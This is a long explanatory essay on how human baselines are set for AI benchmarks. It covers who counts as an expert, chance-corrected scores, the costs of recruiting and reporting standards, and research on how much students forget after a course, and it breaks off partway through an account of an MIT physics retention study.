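# Human baselines in AI evaluations: who counts as an expert, and how forgetting and specialization affect the comparison

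## What a human baseline is and what it is for

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a test also given to an AI model. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks "standardized tests" for AI. The article is about the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

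A model's raw score on a test means little until we know how people did on the same test. The people who take it to provide that comparison are called baseliners. They represent a larger population, the reference group, which might be licensed doctors or everyone with a PhD in physics. *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human baseline in only 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images.

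Human baselines, where they exist, tend to appear in claims like the one in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) about GPQA, a multiple-choice science test written by PhD experts. Experts set a baseline of 70%, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the test was released in late 2023. By December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2.

Model scores have since risen slightly and are now near the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard for the 198 hardest questions, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7%. Vals AI, another testing firm, has archived the test. The leaderboard in its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) had a top score of 95.45% at the start of September.

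The human baseline is less certain than the model scores. Artificial Analysis gives 65% for the PhD experts and OpenAI gives 70%, probably because OpenAI had recruited its own PhDs to take the test. The difference hardly matters when a model scores 96%, but it would have determined whether a model scoring 67% beat the experts.

### The jobs a baseline does

The least demanding use of a human baseline is to show that people can do the task at all. Benchmark makers need this because a task that every model fails may be hard, or it may be broken, with a wrong answer key or missing information. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes such a check. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, brought 458 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and let each person try a game once. It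 dropped or revised games that proved too hard, and each remaining game was beaten independently by at least two people. The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 on this result.

That claim is true of the group but false of nearly everyone in it. The results ARC Prize released for 25 of the games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. In one game, 2 of 14 players finished. The same gap between group and individual results appeared on an earlier test in the series. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that crowd-workers averaged 64% on a set of tasks, 99% of which were solved by at least one of the ten people assigned to each.

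A baseline also gives meaning to a model's score, and the choice of human matters more for this purpose. ARC-AGI-3 scores players partly on how few actions they need. ARC Prize at first compared everyone with the second-best human on each level, then switched to the median player because one lucky run could determine the baseline. Together with a change to the cap on each level's score, the switch moved total scores by only about half a percentage point. But a perfect score now means keeping up with the median player rather than the second-best of about ten people.

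GPT-6 Astra is ahead of the human baseline by the newer standard. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, in a setup that let it carry its earlier reasoning forward. ARC Prize says the model surpassed human parity on this measure. The human median covers only players who completed the level. On a level that stopped most people, the "median human" is therefore a typical member of the minority who completed it, so the result is stronger than it sounds as a comparison with the general public. ARC Prize does not take the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed environments with fixed rules.

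Human baselines are also used to support claims that reach the newspapers, such as that a model is "PhD-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman". *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that OpenAI's model o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, after OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. The same announcement later says that this result does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". Finding out whether people with PhDs actually solve the problems that others expect them to solve requires testing people, because testing models cannot show it.

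Such claims were already a problem before GPQA. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded that a Microsoft model had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, against a human baseline of 89.8, and warned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the language benchmarks of the day and found no real evidence of superhuman performance in any of them, nor proof of the opposite, because nobody had run the comparison properly. Models have changed greatly since 2023, so the paper's verdict on their ability is out of date, but its complaint about unfair comparisons does not depend on how good the models are.

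### Taking out the lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test a person who knows nothing still gets some answers right. With four options and blind guessing the expected score is 25%. As *FactoryBench* (2026) points out, a score of one half demonstrates nothing if chance alone would give one half, and demonstrates something if chance would give a quarter. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected score:

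chance-corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

The formula follows from assuming that a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random among *n* options on the rest. Her expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*, and solving for *k* gives the formula, with 1/*n* as the guessing rate. *MuseBench* (2026) applies the same correction to each question separately because its questions differ in the number of options.

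Artificial Analysis gives a score of 34% for skilled non-experts on GPQA, which uses four-choice questions. Correcting for guessing gives (0.34 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.09/0.75 = 0.12, so the score corresponds to knowing about an eighth of the material rather than a third. Someone who knows the answers to 12 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 88 will, on average, get a quarter of the guesses right, for a total of 12 + 22 = 34.

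The correction also changes OpenAI's comparison. GPT-4's score falls from 39% to 19%, the experts' from 70% to 60%, and GPT-5.2's from 92% to 89%. This takes GPT-4 from more than half the experts' score to less than a third of it.

These figures are approximate, because people can know something about a question without knowing the answer. Someone who can always rule out one wrong option, and then picks at random among the other three, will average 33% without being sure of a single answer. Her corrected score would be 11%. A well-made wrong option can also push people below chance, which makes the corrected score negative. "About 12% known" is therefore a rough estimate, but a much better one than 34%.

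### Whom the baseline stands for

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question "compared to which humans?" when discussing what would count as human-level AI, but leaves the details aside and settles for the median human. People who talk about human baselines may mean any of at least four kinds of human.

One possible baseline is the typical person. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. They would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to tools, and the system's result would be the percentage of them it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar bar, the "well-educated adult". This kind of baseline seems right for broad mental abilities but is nearly useless for a test like GPQA. Skilled non-experts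 reach only 34% on that test, so a typical adult would presumably score near chance, and beating that score would not show how the system compares with physicists.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, widen the reference group to the world's population. They place each question at a level *L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of all living people who would answer it correctly. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in a hundred would answer correctly is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that were tested, and tell it to allow for factors including specialization and forgetting after schooling. Naming both effects is useful, but the method relies on the language model's estimates of their size, not on measurements.

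A second possible baseline is the person who would otherwise do the job. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of realistic work tasks, recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation and an average of fourteen. An employer deciding which work to give a model wants this comparison. Forgetting also matters less here, because people mostly remember the work they have done recently and are not tested on whatever else they studied at university.

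Others mean the best person alive. This is easy to apply in chess. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives a rating of about 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the very best human and 3700 for the best programs, so the programs win whichever human is the baseline. Few other activities rank everyone in the world on one scale, so in practice "the best" means the best of those who took part. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, had at least two experts from a pool of 24 attempt each task and used the best attempt as its expert baseline. More people per task could have raised that baseline but not lowered it. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

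A percentile also needs a defined population. The "Levels of AGI" scale, as summarized in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), puts "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "superhuman" above 100% of humans. The percentile doesn't specify what those adults are skilled at or how recently they practiced it.

The last candidate is an ideal person who remembers everything they were ever taught. No such person takes the test, so this baseline has to be inferred from a syllabus and an answer key. People can easily compare models with this ideal without meaning to, by taking "PhD-level" to cover everything a PhD once had to pass an exam in. That is course-level knowledge, what a student should know on the day of a course's final exam, added up over every course in the degree. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*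 goes further and defines full AGI as matching top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, though it concedes that no human has this kind of intelligence, only large collections of experts taken together.

The same 70% on GPQA can be interpreted in several of these ways. For this reason, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which evaluators who cite human performance state which humans they mean and under which conditions those people worked.

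### Equal at every skill, or competitive overall

Katja Grace (2015) pointed out a related problem with the phrase "human-level AI" in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. If a machine's skills improve at different rates, by the time it acquires the last human skill it will be far better than people at many others. She noted that a human-level AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than people at arithmetic.

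AI Impacts, the research project that published her post, distinguishes two meanings of the term in a 2014 page. In the first, a machine is at least as good as a person at each skill, so it will look "very super-human" when it arrives. In the second, it is competitive with a person overall but has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. According to the page, this looser meaning is hard to pin down because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and in that sense a microscope might count as superhuman. *From AGI to ASI* now assumes that abilities will be uneven, stating that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks".

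People's abilities are also uneven, and no single physicist can match the expertise of the whole profession. If evaluators put each question to a specialist in its topic and add up the results, they get a composite baseline, which is one human score built from several people's answers. That score may be higher than any of those people could reach alone, so a model could fall short of it and still beat every individual who contributed.

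Some people who follow AI closely suspect that expert benchmarks greatly overrate the breadth of their experts' knowledge. They think someone with a physics PhD knows the parts of physics far from their own research at about undergraduate level. Experts may also have gaps within their specialty, as when a neurologist forgets the nerves that never matter in the clinic. The same people suspect that many new physics graduates would do badly if they retook their second-year finals without preparation.

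These impressions don't come from giving anyone an exam. They also combine two effects that could differ greatly in size: forgetting what one once knew, and never having learned what lies outside one's field. Psychologists and medical educators can test the first by retesting people years after a course, and benchmark makers can test the second by giving experts questions from a neighbouring discipline.

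A model that beats the measured score of real PhDs has beaten real PhDs on that test, however much they had forgotten. So if the conjecture is right, readers have been wrong about what a PhD knows, but models have not necessarily been overrated. An anecdote from the same source points the other way. It suggests that a working computer scientist may owe much of his lead over recent graduates to knowing the introductory courses better than they do. People might not forget basic material they use for years, and could well know it better than they did on the day of the exam.

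## How evaluators decide who counts as an expert

An expert can be someone who is good at something, or someone whom others regard as good at it. *An Introduction to the Second Edition of the Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* quotes dictionary definitions of both kinds. One describes a person who is "very skillful and well-informed in some special field", the other a person whose judgment has authority with the public or with peers. Evaluators want the first kind for a human baseline, but they have to recruit people before seeing how they do on the test, so they mostly rely on signs of recognition, such as a degree, a job title or a well-known employer. These signs help only if recognized experts perform better, which psychologists were studying long before anyone needed a human score for an AI benchmark.

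### Degrees and certificates

A degree is easy to verify, and it shows that its holder once passed a set of exams and, for a PhD, spent several years researching a narrow subject. It doesn't show how much the holder still knows. Evaluators also apply the criterion loosely. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has compiled published human scores on 17 benchmarks, records that the "domain experts" in the original GPQA study either had PhDs or were working towards them. In *SciPredict* (2026), where people predicted the results of experiments, 74.4% of the human group had doctorates and the rest had master's or bachelor's degrees.

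A person's level of education can be a poor guide to their mathematical skill, as the human baseline for MATH shows. MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and did all their calculations by hand. A computer science PhD student who did not like mathematics solved 8, or 40%. A student who was indifferent to the subject solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The remaining two solved 18 each, or 90%. One of them had a perfect score in a national school competition and had qualified several times for the US olympiad, and the other had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

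The paper's introduction and the Policy Lab's compilation mention only the PhD student's 40% and the medallist's 90%, which the compilation files under "skilled generalist" and "top performer". Each score comes from one person answering only 20 problems, so the 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates are wide, at about 22% to 61% for the student and 70% to 97% for the medallist. These intervals account for chance in which problems came up, but not for how much another computer science PhD student's score might have differed. Hendrycks and colleagues also write that expert-level performance is "theoretically 100%" given enough time. Nobody in the group scored 100%, although the medallist lost both points to arithmetic slips.

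A narrower requirement works better. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, required a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. It also required at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming, and the evaluators checked résumés. Without the Python requirement, some good biologists would presumably have failed because they couldn't program well enough, and the baseline would have understated what biologists with the right skills can do.

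There is good evidence that a specific qualification can affect accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025) asked 481 German clinicians and an image-recognition model to decide whether each of 30 photographs of chronic wounds showed skin softened by prolonged contact with fluid. Dermatologists, dermatology residents and nurses certified in wound care averaged 85.0%, compared with 73.2% for clinicians without such training. The model scored 90%.

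The same data support different conclusions depending on which clinicians the model is compared with. The model was significantly better than the clinicians without the qualification, but not significantly better than those with it. It was also not significantly better than all 481 together after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Kücking and colleagues note that, of nine skin cancer studies in an earlier review, seven described their human participants' expertise by job title at most and the other two did not describe it at all.

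The wound study may somewhat overstate the qualified group's skill. Specialists with the same wound-care certification as that group set the answer key, and the researchers kept only photographs on which all the specialists agreed. The qualified group was therefore trying to match the judgment of people with the same training. Many expert-written benchmarks share this feature, since the question writers tend to come from the same profession as the people who answer.

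### Years on the job and former employers

Evaluators who don't define experts by degree usually define them by years of work. This selects people who were good enough to stay in the occupation, and who have probably used at least some of its knowledge recently. In the wound study, clinicians with more than five years of experience averaged 80.4%, against 73.1% for the rest. But when the researchers held qualification, self-confidence and other characteristics constant, each extra year added an estimated 0.1 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval extends to 0.3 points a year, or 6 points over two decades, so experience may still have improved scores.

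Long careers do not reliably produce skill. The psychologist Anders Ericsson's explanation was that top performance comes from deliberate practice, meaning exercises just beyond one's present ability, done with feedback that shows what to correct. A pianist repeating a difficult passage is practising in this sense, but a doctor seeing a thousandth routine patient may not be. Feedback also has to be informative. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can teach accurately only if the task is predictable.

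That may be why experience does predict accuracy in some trades. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* reports on specialists who judged the quality of schisandra fruit, a Chinese herbal medicine. Those with longer careers were more accurate, while education and type of work made no difference. Someone who grades the same fruit for decades gets constant practice at judging the same few features. No job gives comparable practice in everything covered by a benchmark that spans a whole discipline.

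OpenAI's *GDPval* required recruits to have at least four years of work experience and a résumé showing professional recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These filters select for successful professionals, but some who rise into management may do less hands-on work than they once did. The recruits built the tasks from their own work, and other professionals then compared the human output with a model's without knowing which was which.

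Claude Opus 4.1, then the best model, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons in 2025. Models have improved greatly since then.

*GDPval* also lists some of its experts' former employers, including Goldman Sachs, the US Department of Defense and Budget Rent a Car. Other evaluators do the same. *TasteVal*, for example, mentions that its recruits had worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. A selective employer has already done some of the screening for the evaluator. But employers hire for many reasons besides the ability a benchmark measures, and people at the same well-known organization can do very different jobs.

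Familiarity with a particular workplace can matter far more than general experience. METR, an independent AI evaluator, measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, defined as the time a person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) draws on more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to estimate these times. The people who made these attempts were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

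The researchers then gave some real problems from METR's code to outside contractors from this pool, and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both solutions were good enough to use. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes. The researchers had times from both groups for only four problems, so the ratio is rough, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. The contractors often did not know the tools the project used. One asked "what is bootstrapping again?" and seemed to have forgotten a standard statistical method.

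People who qualify as experts can differ in how well they know a particular project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need a fraction of that time.

### Nomination by peers

Evaluators who can't judge a field themselves may ask people in it whom to invite. Nomination selects for reputation, which people tend to agree on. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 participants from medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, participants privately rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's subject.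 Self-ratings and peer ratings were closely correlated (0.85). In every workshop, people with more years of experience also got higher ratings.

The participants then estimated between five and ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew. The researchers measured each person's error, so a negative correlation between error and status means that highly rated people were more accurate. The six correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

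This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the workshops were small. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 in size to be statistically significant. Four of the six first-round correlations and five of the six later ones were also in the expected direction. Weighting each workshop by its size gives an average of about −0.18 in both rounds, which would mean that status explains about 3% of the differences in accuracy. Status may therefore be slightly informative, but it is a poor way to choose the most accurate person in a group. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

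Later studies of judgment are mostly consistent with this. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports on 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Their accuracy did not clearly differ by academic title, age, type of employer or how they were recruited (18 were recommended by another participant). The 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report did seem better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

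*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* tested whether specialists could predict if other laboratories would reproduce published results. Researchers did no better on the studies for which the organizers had identified them as experts. Their average error score was 0.61 on those studies and 0.52 on the others (lower is better), a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were also more optimistic about work in their own area.

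Participants in all these tests estimated uncertain quantities or events. Training should matter more on a benchmark of established facts and standard problems, as it did for the nurses and doctors looking at wounds. The research on status is a good reason to distrust seniority as a measure of accuracy, but not to doubt that a physicist knows more physics than a layperson.

### Choosing people by how they perform

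Some evaluators follow Burgman's advice and give candidates a qualification test to remove people who lied on their résumés, misunderstood the task or stopped trying. Testing can also raise the baseline artificially. The Policy Lab's compilation gives a human score of 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, from annotators with at least a bachelor's degree who had passed a qualification exam. Graduates in general might do worse, and a high score is less surprising the more closely the exam questions resemble the benchmark.

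A rank or percentile on a competitive exam gives more information than a pass, because it sorts people who have all passed. It selects for knowledge and speed on the day of the exam, and often for months of preparation. Its meaning depends on who else took the exam and how long ago the exam took place. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab suspects that the highest human scores in the literature reflect test-taking skill and familiarity with the format as well as mastery of the subject. In one small example of the limits, a three-time olympiad gold medallist and a student with a lesser competition record got the same score on MATH, because the test was too short and too easy to separate them.

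Ericsson's criterion, as Larrick and Feiler describe it, is a measured track record of superior performance that a person can reproduce. Their example of someone who lacks one is an astrologer whose reasoning is consistent, perhaps eloquent, but unrelated to what happens. Track records are hard to get, however. Chess players have ratings and weather forecasters have archives, but hardly anyone records how often a chemist is right. An evaluator who creates a record by testing candidates has to use new questions for the baseline, because some of the people chosen will have been lucky on the first test.

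METR's method comes close to choosing experts after the fact. Kwa and colleagues estimate how long a task takes from successful attempts only, so in practice the expert for each task is whoever finished it. They point out that this understates what models can do because it makes the estimated times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

Some work has no answer key, and judging its quality is part of the skill. Lee et al. (2012) summarize a theory of expertise for such cases, which they trace to Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*. Experts must be able to tell different cases apart, and they must do it consistently. An evaluator can check both by showing a judge the same cases more than once and calculating an index:

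index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is the variance between the judge's ratings of different cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. Suppose two doctors each rate the severity of three X-rays twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. The first gives 2 and 3 to the mildest, 5 and 5 to the next, and 7 and 8 to the worst. Her discrimination is 12.5 and her inconsistency is 1/3, so her index, the ratio of the two, is 37.5. The second gives the same X-rays 2 and 6, 5 and 5, and 8 and 4. His ratings have the same average as hers, but his discrimination is 2 and his inconsistency is 16/3, so his index is 0.375.

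Researchers have applied such measures to livestock judging, auditing, hiring and medical assessment. The index can rule people out as experts, but it can't establish that anyone is right. A doctor who reversed the scale, giving 8 and 7 to the mildest X-ray and 3 and 2 to the worst, would also score 37.5. In AI evaluation, the method seems most useful for choosing graders. In METR's experiment with its own code, the maintainers' scores for the submitted solutions correlated at 88% to 91%, while the contractors' correlated at only 50% to 60%. These correlations measure agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, but they still suggest that the maintainers would be the better graders.

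Chi (2006), in *Two Approaches to the Study of Experts' Characteristics*, draws a distinction that helps sort these criteria. The absolute approach studies truly exceptional people, whom researchers can identify from their past achievements. The relative approach compares people who know more with people who know less, so an expert is anyone well ahead of a novice. The olympiad medallist is an expert in the absolute sense. Most baseliners are experts only in the relative sense, so a model that outscores them has reached a level that many trained people reach.

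### Cost, and who agrees to take the test

Good human comparison groups are expensive. For the 220 tasks in its public set, *GDPval* reports that a task takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361 on average. One attempt at every task would cost about $79,000 at median wages, and OpenAI notes that people this experienced probably cost more. Each comparison also took over an hour to grade. These costs explain why groups are often tiny. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people other than the task authors attempted each task. In *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video post-production, three trained editors did each of the selected tasks.

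| Test | People | How evaluators described or chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues | 6 | University students, from one who disliked mathematics to an olympiad medallist | 40%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 90%, 90% |
| *GDPval* | Professionals in 44 occupations | At least 4 years in the occupation, plus résumé, interview and quiz | Best model of 2025 won or tied 47.6% |
| METR's longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues | 558 attempts | Professionals with about 5 years of relevant experience | 286 attempts succeeded |
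| Wound images, Kücking and colleagues | 481 | Clinicians, 249 with a specialist qualification and 232 without | 85.0% with, 73.2% without |
| *AgenticVBench* | 3 per task | Trained video editors | A reference line, not an upper limit |
| *AppSci-Bench* | 2 per task | People other than the task authors, with an AI assistant allowed | Agent behind the better person on most tasks |

Pay also affects who takes part. *ABC-Bench* recruited through the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid $200 per finished task, with a limit of five hours. Someone who needs all five hours earns $40 an hour. A busy senior scientist is unlikely to accept that, so participants will tend to be early in their careers, between jobs or curious about AI. It is hard to know which way this biases the score, because a recent graduate may remember more textbook material than a professor, and people who volunteer for tests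 may be good at them.

Pay can distort results even when evaluators recruit the right people. METR's contractors received bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that these bonuses gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Some recorded human failures therefore resulted from contractors' decisions to pursue higher pay.

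*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, reports no human baseline. It gives cost as one reason, since a reliable figure would need several qualified modellers per task. The other reason is that the pass rate would depend on how experienced the modellers were, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and there is no standard choice for these conditions. Instead, the benchmark labels each task with the expertise it requires and the time a person would need.

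The cost argument is convincing. The other argument, that scores depend on which people are chosen, applies to every published human baseline. It also applies to the labels, because estimates of difficulty and time depend on who makes them. This variation is a reason to describe the people carefully. A pass rate for modellers with five years' experience and one day per task would be useful to anyone who employs such modellers, even if a different group would have scored differently.

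### What an evaluation should disclose

The most detailed rules for describing human experts come from tests of dangerous capabilities, where a wrong comparison could affect whether a company releases a model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a badly designed evaluation can still meet it.

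A model report that includes a human baseline must at least state the number of participants and their qualifications. If it calls them experts, it must also state their specific fields and their education or relevant professional experience. For full credit, it must explain how the evaluators recruited them and disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as drawing everyone from one research group. These details must appear in the model report itself, even if another organization ran the human test and described it elsewhere. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty for the human score. Such a measure would have made the weakness of MATH's two well-known human scores obvious.

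A report without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid explanations to be either that cost, law or safety made a baseline infeasible, or that a baseline would have been uninformative, for instance because weaker models had already far outperformed experts.

They illustrate the standard with an invented group of 15 people, all with PhDs: six in microbiology, four in synthetic biology, three in biochemistry and two in virology. Members of the group have 4 to 28 years of experience and were recruited through an existing network, referrals and direct invitations to authors. Thirteen of them worked in the United States. These details let a reader judge what the group could represent, whereas a more impressive-sounding description such as "leading biosecurity experts" would be almost impossible to check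 or reproduce.

A group with modest expertise can be a useful baseline if it is fully described. If a model beats freelance programmers with five years' experience who have never seen the code before, an employer can decide whether that matters, and another evaluator can recruit a similar group and repeat the test. But such a group can't support a claim about the best people in a field, and it may set the bar too low. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low human score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A full description also doesn't make up for a small sample. Hendrycks and colleagues described their participants unusually well, including how much they liked mathematics, but tested only six students.

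To earn full credit under STREAM, a report must give the experts' education or relevant professional experience, but it need not state when they last studied or used the material in the questions. That timing could change a score considerably. A report can group a virologist who has 20 years in the laboratory with one who finished her doctoral exams last month, although they may have forgotten very different amounts.

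## What students still know years after a course

How much people still know of a subject depends mainly on how well they learned it, how long ago that was, and whether they have used it since. Psychologists use "retention interval" for the time between learning or last using something and being tested on it, and "rehearsal" for any use or review during that time. Laboratory work makes an experienced virologist rehearse some parts of the subject almost daily, but they may not have used or reviewed the rest since university.

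Students are the easiest people to study, because universities keep their old scores and can usually find them again.

### The shape of forgetting

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published measurements of his own forgetting in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables and later recorded how much less work he needed to learn them again, a measure known as savings. He forgot a lot at first and then more and more slowly. A logarithmic curve has this shape:

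*M* = *a* − *b* ln(*t*)

Here *M* is the share remembered, *t* is the time since learning, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the data. Each time *t* doubles, *M* falls by the same number of percentage points. Someone who loses 6 points between the first year and the second loses another 6 between the second and the fourth.

Many memory researchers prefer a power curve, *M* = *at*<sup>−*b*</sup>, in which every doubling of the time multiplies *M* by the same fraction. This curve never quite reaches zero, whereas the logarithmic curve eventually becomes negative, so researchers have to cut it off at zero.

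Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024), in *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, compared these two curves with three others on 916 sets of results from 256 papers. The choice of curve makes an enormous difference to predictions about someone who left university long ago. Suppose a student scores 80% one week after learning some material and 60% after ten weeks. Each of the five curves can pass exactly through both points, but they disagree about what comes later:

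| Curve | Formula | After 100 weeks | After 1,000 weeks (19 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | *M* = *at*<sup>−*b*</sup> | 45% | 34% |
| Logarithmic | *M* = *a* − *b* ln(*t*) | 40% | 20% |
| Hyperbolic in √*t* | *M* = 1/(*a* + *b*√*t*) | 34% | 14% |
| Exponential in √*t* | *M* = *ae*<sup>−*b*√*t*</sup> | 24% | 1% |
| Straight line | *M* = *a* − *bt* | 0%, from week 37 on | 0% |

The same early results are consistent with remembering either a third of the material after 19 years or none of it, so a few weeks of data aren't enough to estimate how much a professor remembers from her student days.

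The logarithmic curve fitted the most data sets best, closely followed by the straight line and the exponential curve. The power curve did worst, although many researchers treat it almost as the default. An older survey by Rubin and Wenzel ranked the power curve second, with straight lines far behind. But Rubin and Wenzel credited a curve whenever it was among the ten best of 105 candidates, which helps any curve that closely resembles a good one. Power and logarithmic curves are very hard to tell apart. Their goodness of fit correlated at 0.98 across the data sets, at least half of which had only three or four time points.

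The length of the study was probably the best predictor of the shape of the forgetting curve. Over short periods, memory usually fell steeply and then more slowly. Over long ones, it more often fell in a straight line, stayed the same or even rose. Complex material also tended to give straight or flat lines, and Radvansky and colleagues put course material in the most complex of their seven classes, along with stories and novels. One explanation they discuss is that people who learned something well can rebuild it from the pieces they still remember. A student who has forgotten the formula for the speed of a falling ball can work it out from conservation of energy, and will keep getting the question right until she forgets conservation of energy too.

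When forgetting follows a straight line, students lose the same number of points every year, which is a growing share of what they have left. The line may also be only the late part of a curve that fell steeply before the first test. That can't explain every case, because in one experiment that tested everyone on the same dates, forgetting followed a straighter line the better people had learned the material.

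The flat results fit the psychologist Harry Bahrick's 1984 study of people who had learned Spanish at school, some of them fifty years earlier. He found that part of their knowledge, called "permastore", had survived for decades with hardly any rehearsal. The 2024 survey may understate how common such stability is, because Radvansky and colleagues dropped 53 data sets that none of their curves fitted well. These data sets covered longer periods than the rest and showed less change from one test to the next.

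After one year, people still know about two-thirds to three-quarters of what they learned in a school or university course, and after two years slightly less than half. These rough averages include the basic science that medical students learn. If forgetting continued at that rate along a logarithmic curve, a student who kept 70% after one year and 48% after two would have 26% after four years and 4% after eight. Bahrick's result suggests that forgetting slows well before then. If so, an expert 20 years out of university might remember only slightly less of a course they haven't used since than an expert ten years out.

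### Retaking freshman mechanics at MIT

In spring 2009, 486 seniors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received an email inviting them to retake the final exam of an unnamed standard first-year course. It was Newtonian mechanics, which they had taken in autumn 2005, seven semesters earlier. The 56 who came earned $75 for working at least three hours and had a one-in-three chance of another $100 that depended on how well they did. Barrantes, Pawl and Pritchard report in *What do Seniors Remember from Freshman Physics?* that the volunteers' grades in the original course were distributed much like those of the whole class. The students didn't know which subject the exam would cover, so they couldn't revise for it or stay away because they disliked physics.

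The new exam had different questions from the one the students had taken in 2005, so the researchers couldn't simply subtract one score from the other. But all the new questions came from other years' finals, and the researchers knew how freshmen had done on them. They first worked out how many standard deviations above or below the class average each student had scored in 2005, a number called a z-score. They then put it on the new exam's scale:

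rescaled 2005 score = *z* × *σ* + *μ*

Here *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of freshmen's scores on the new exam's questions. If those were 70 and 15, a student who scored one standard deviation above average in 2005 would get a rescaled score of 85, which estimates what she would have scored on the new exam as a freshman. The method assumes that one year's MIT freshmen are about as able as another's. It gave a few students more than 100 points because the new exam was easier than the old one.

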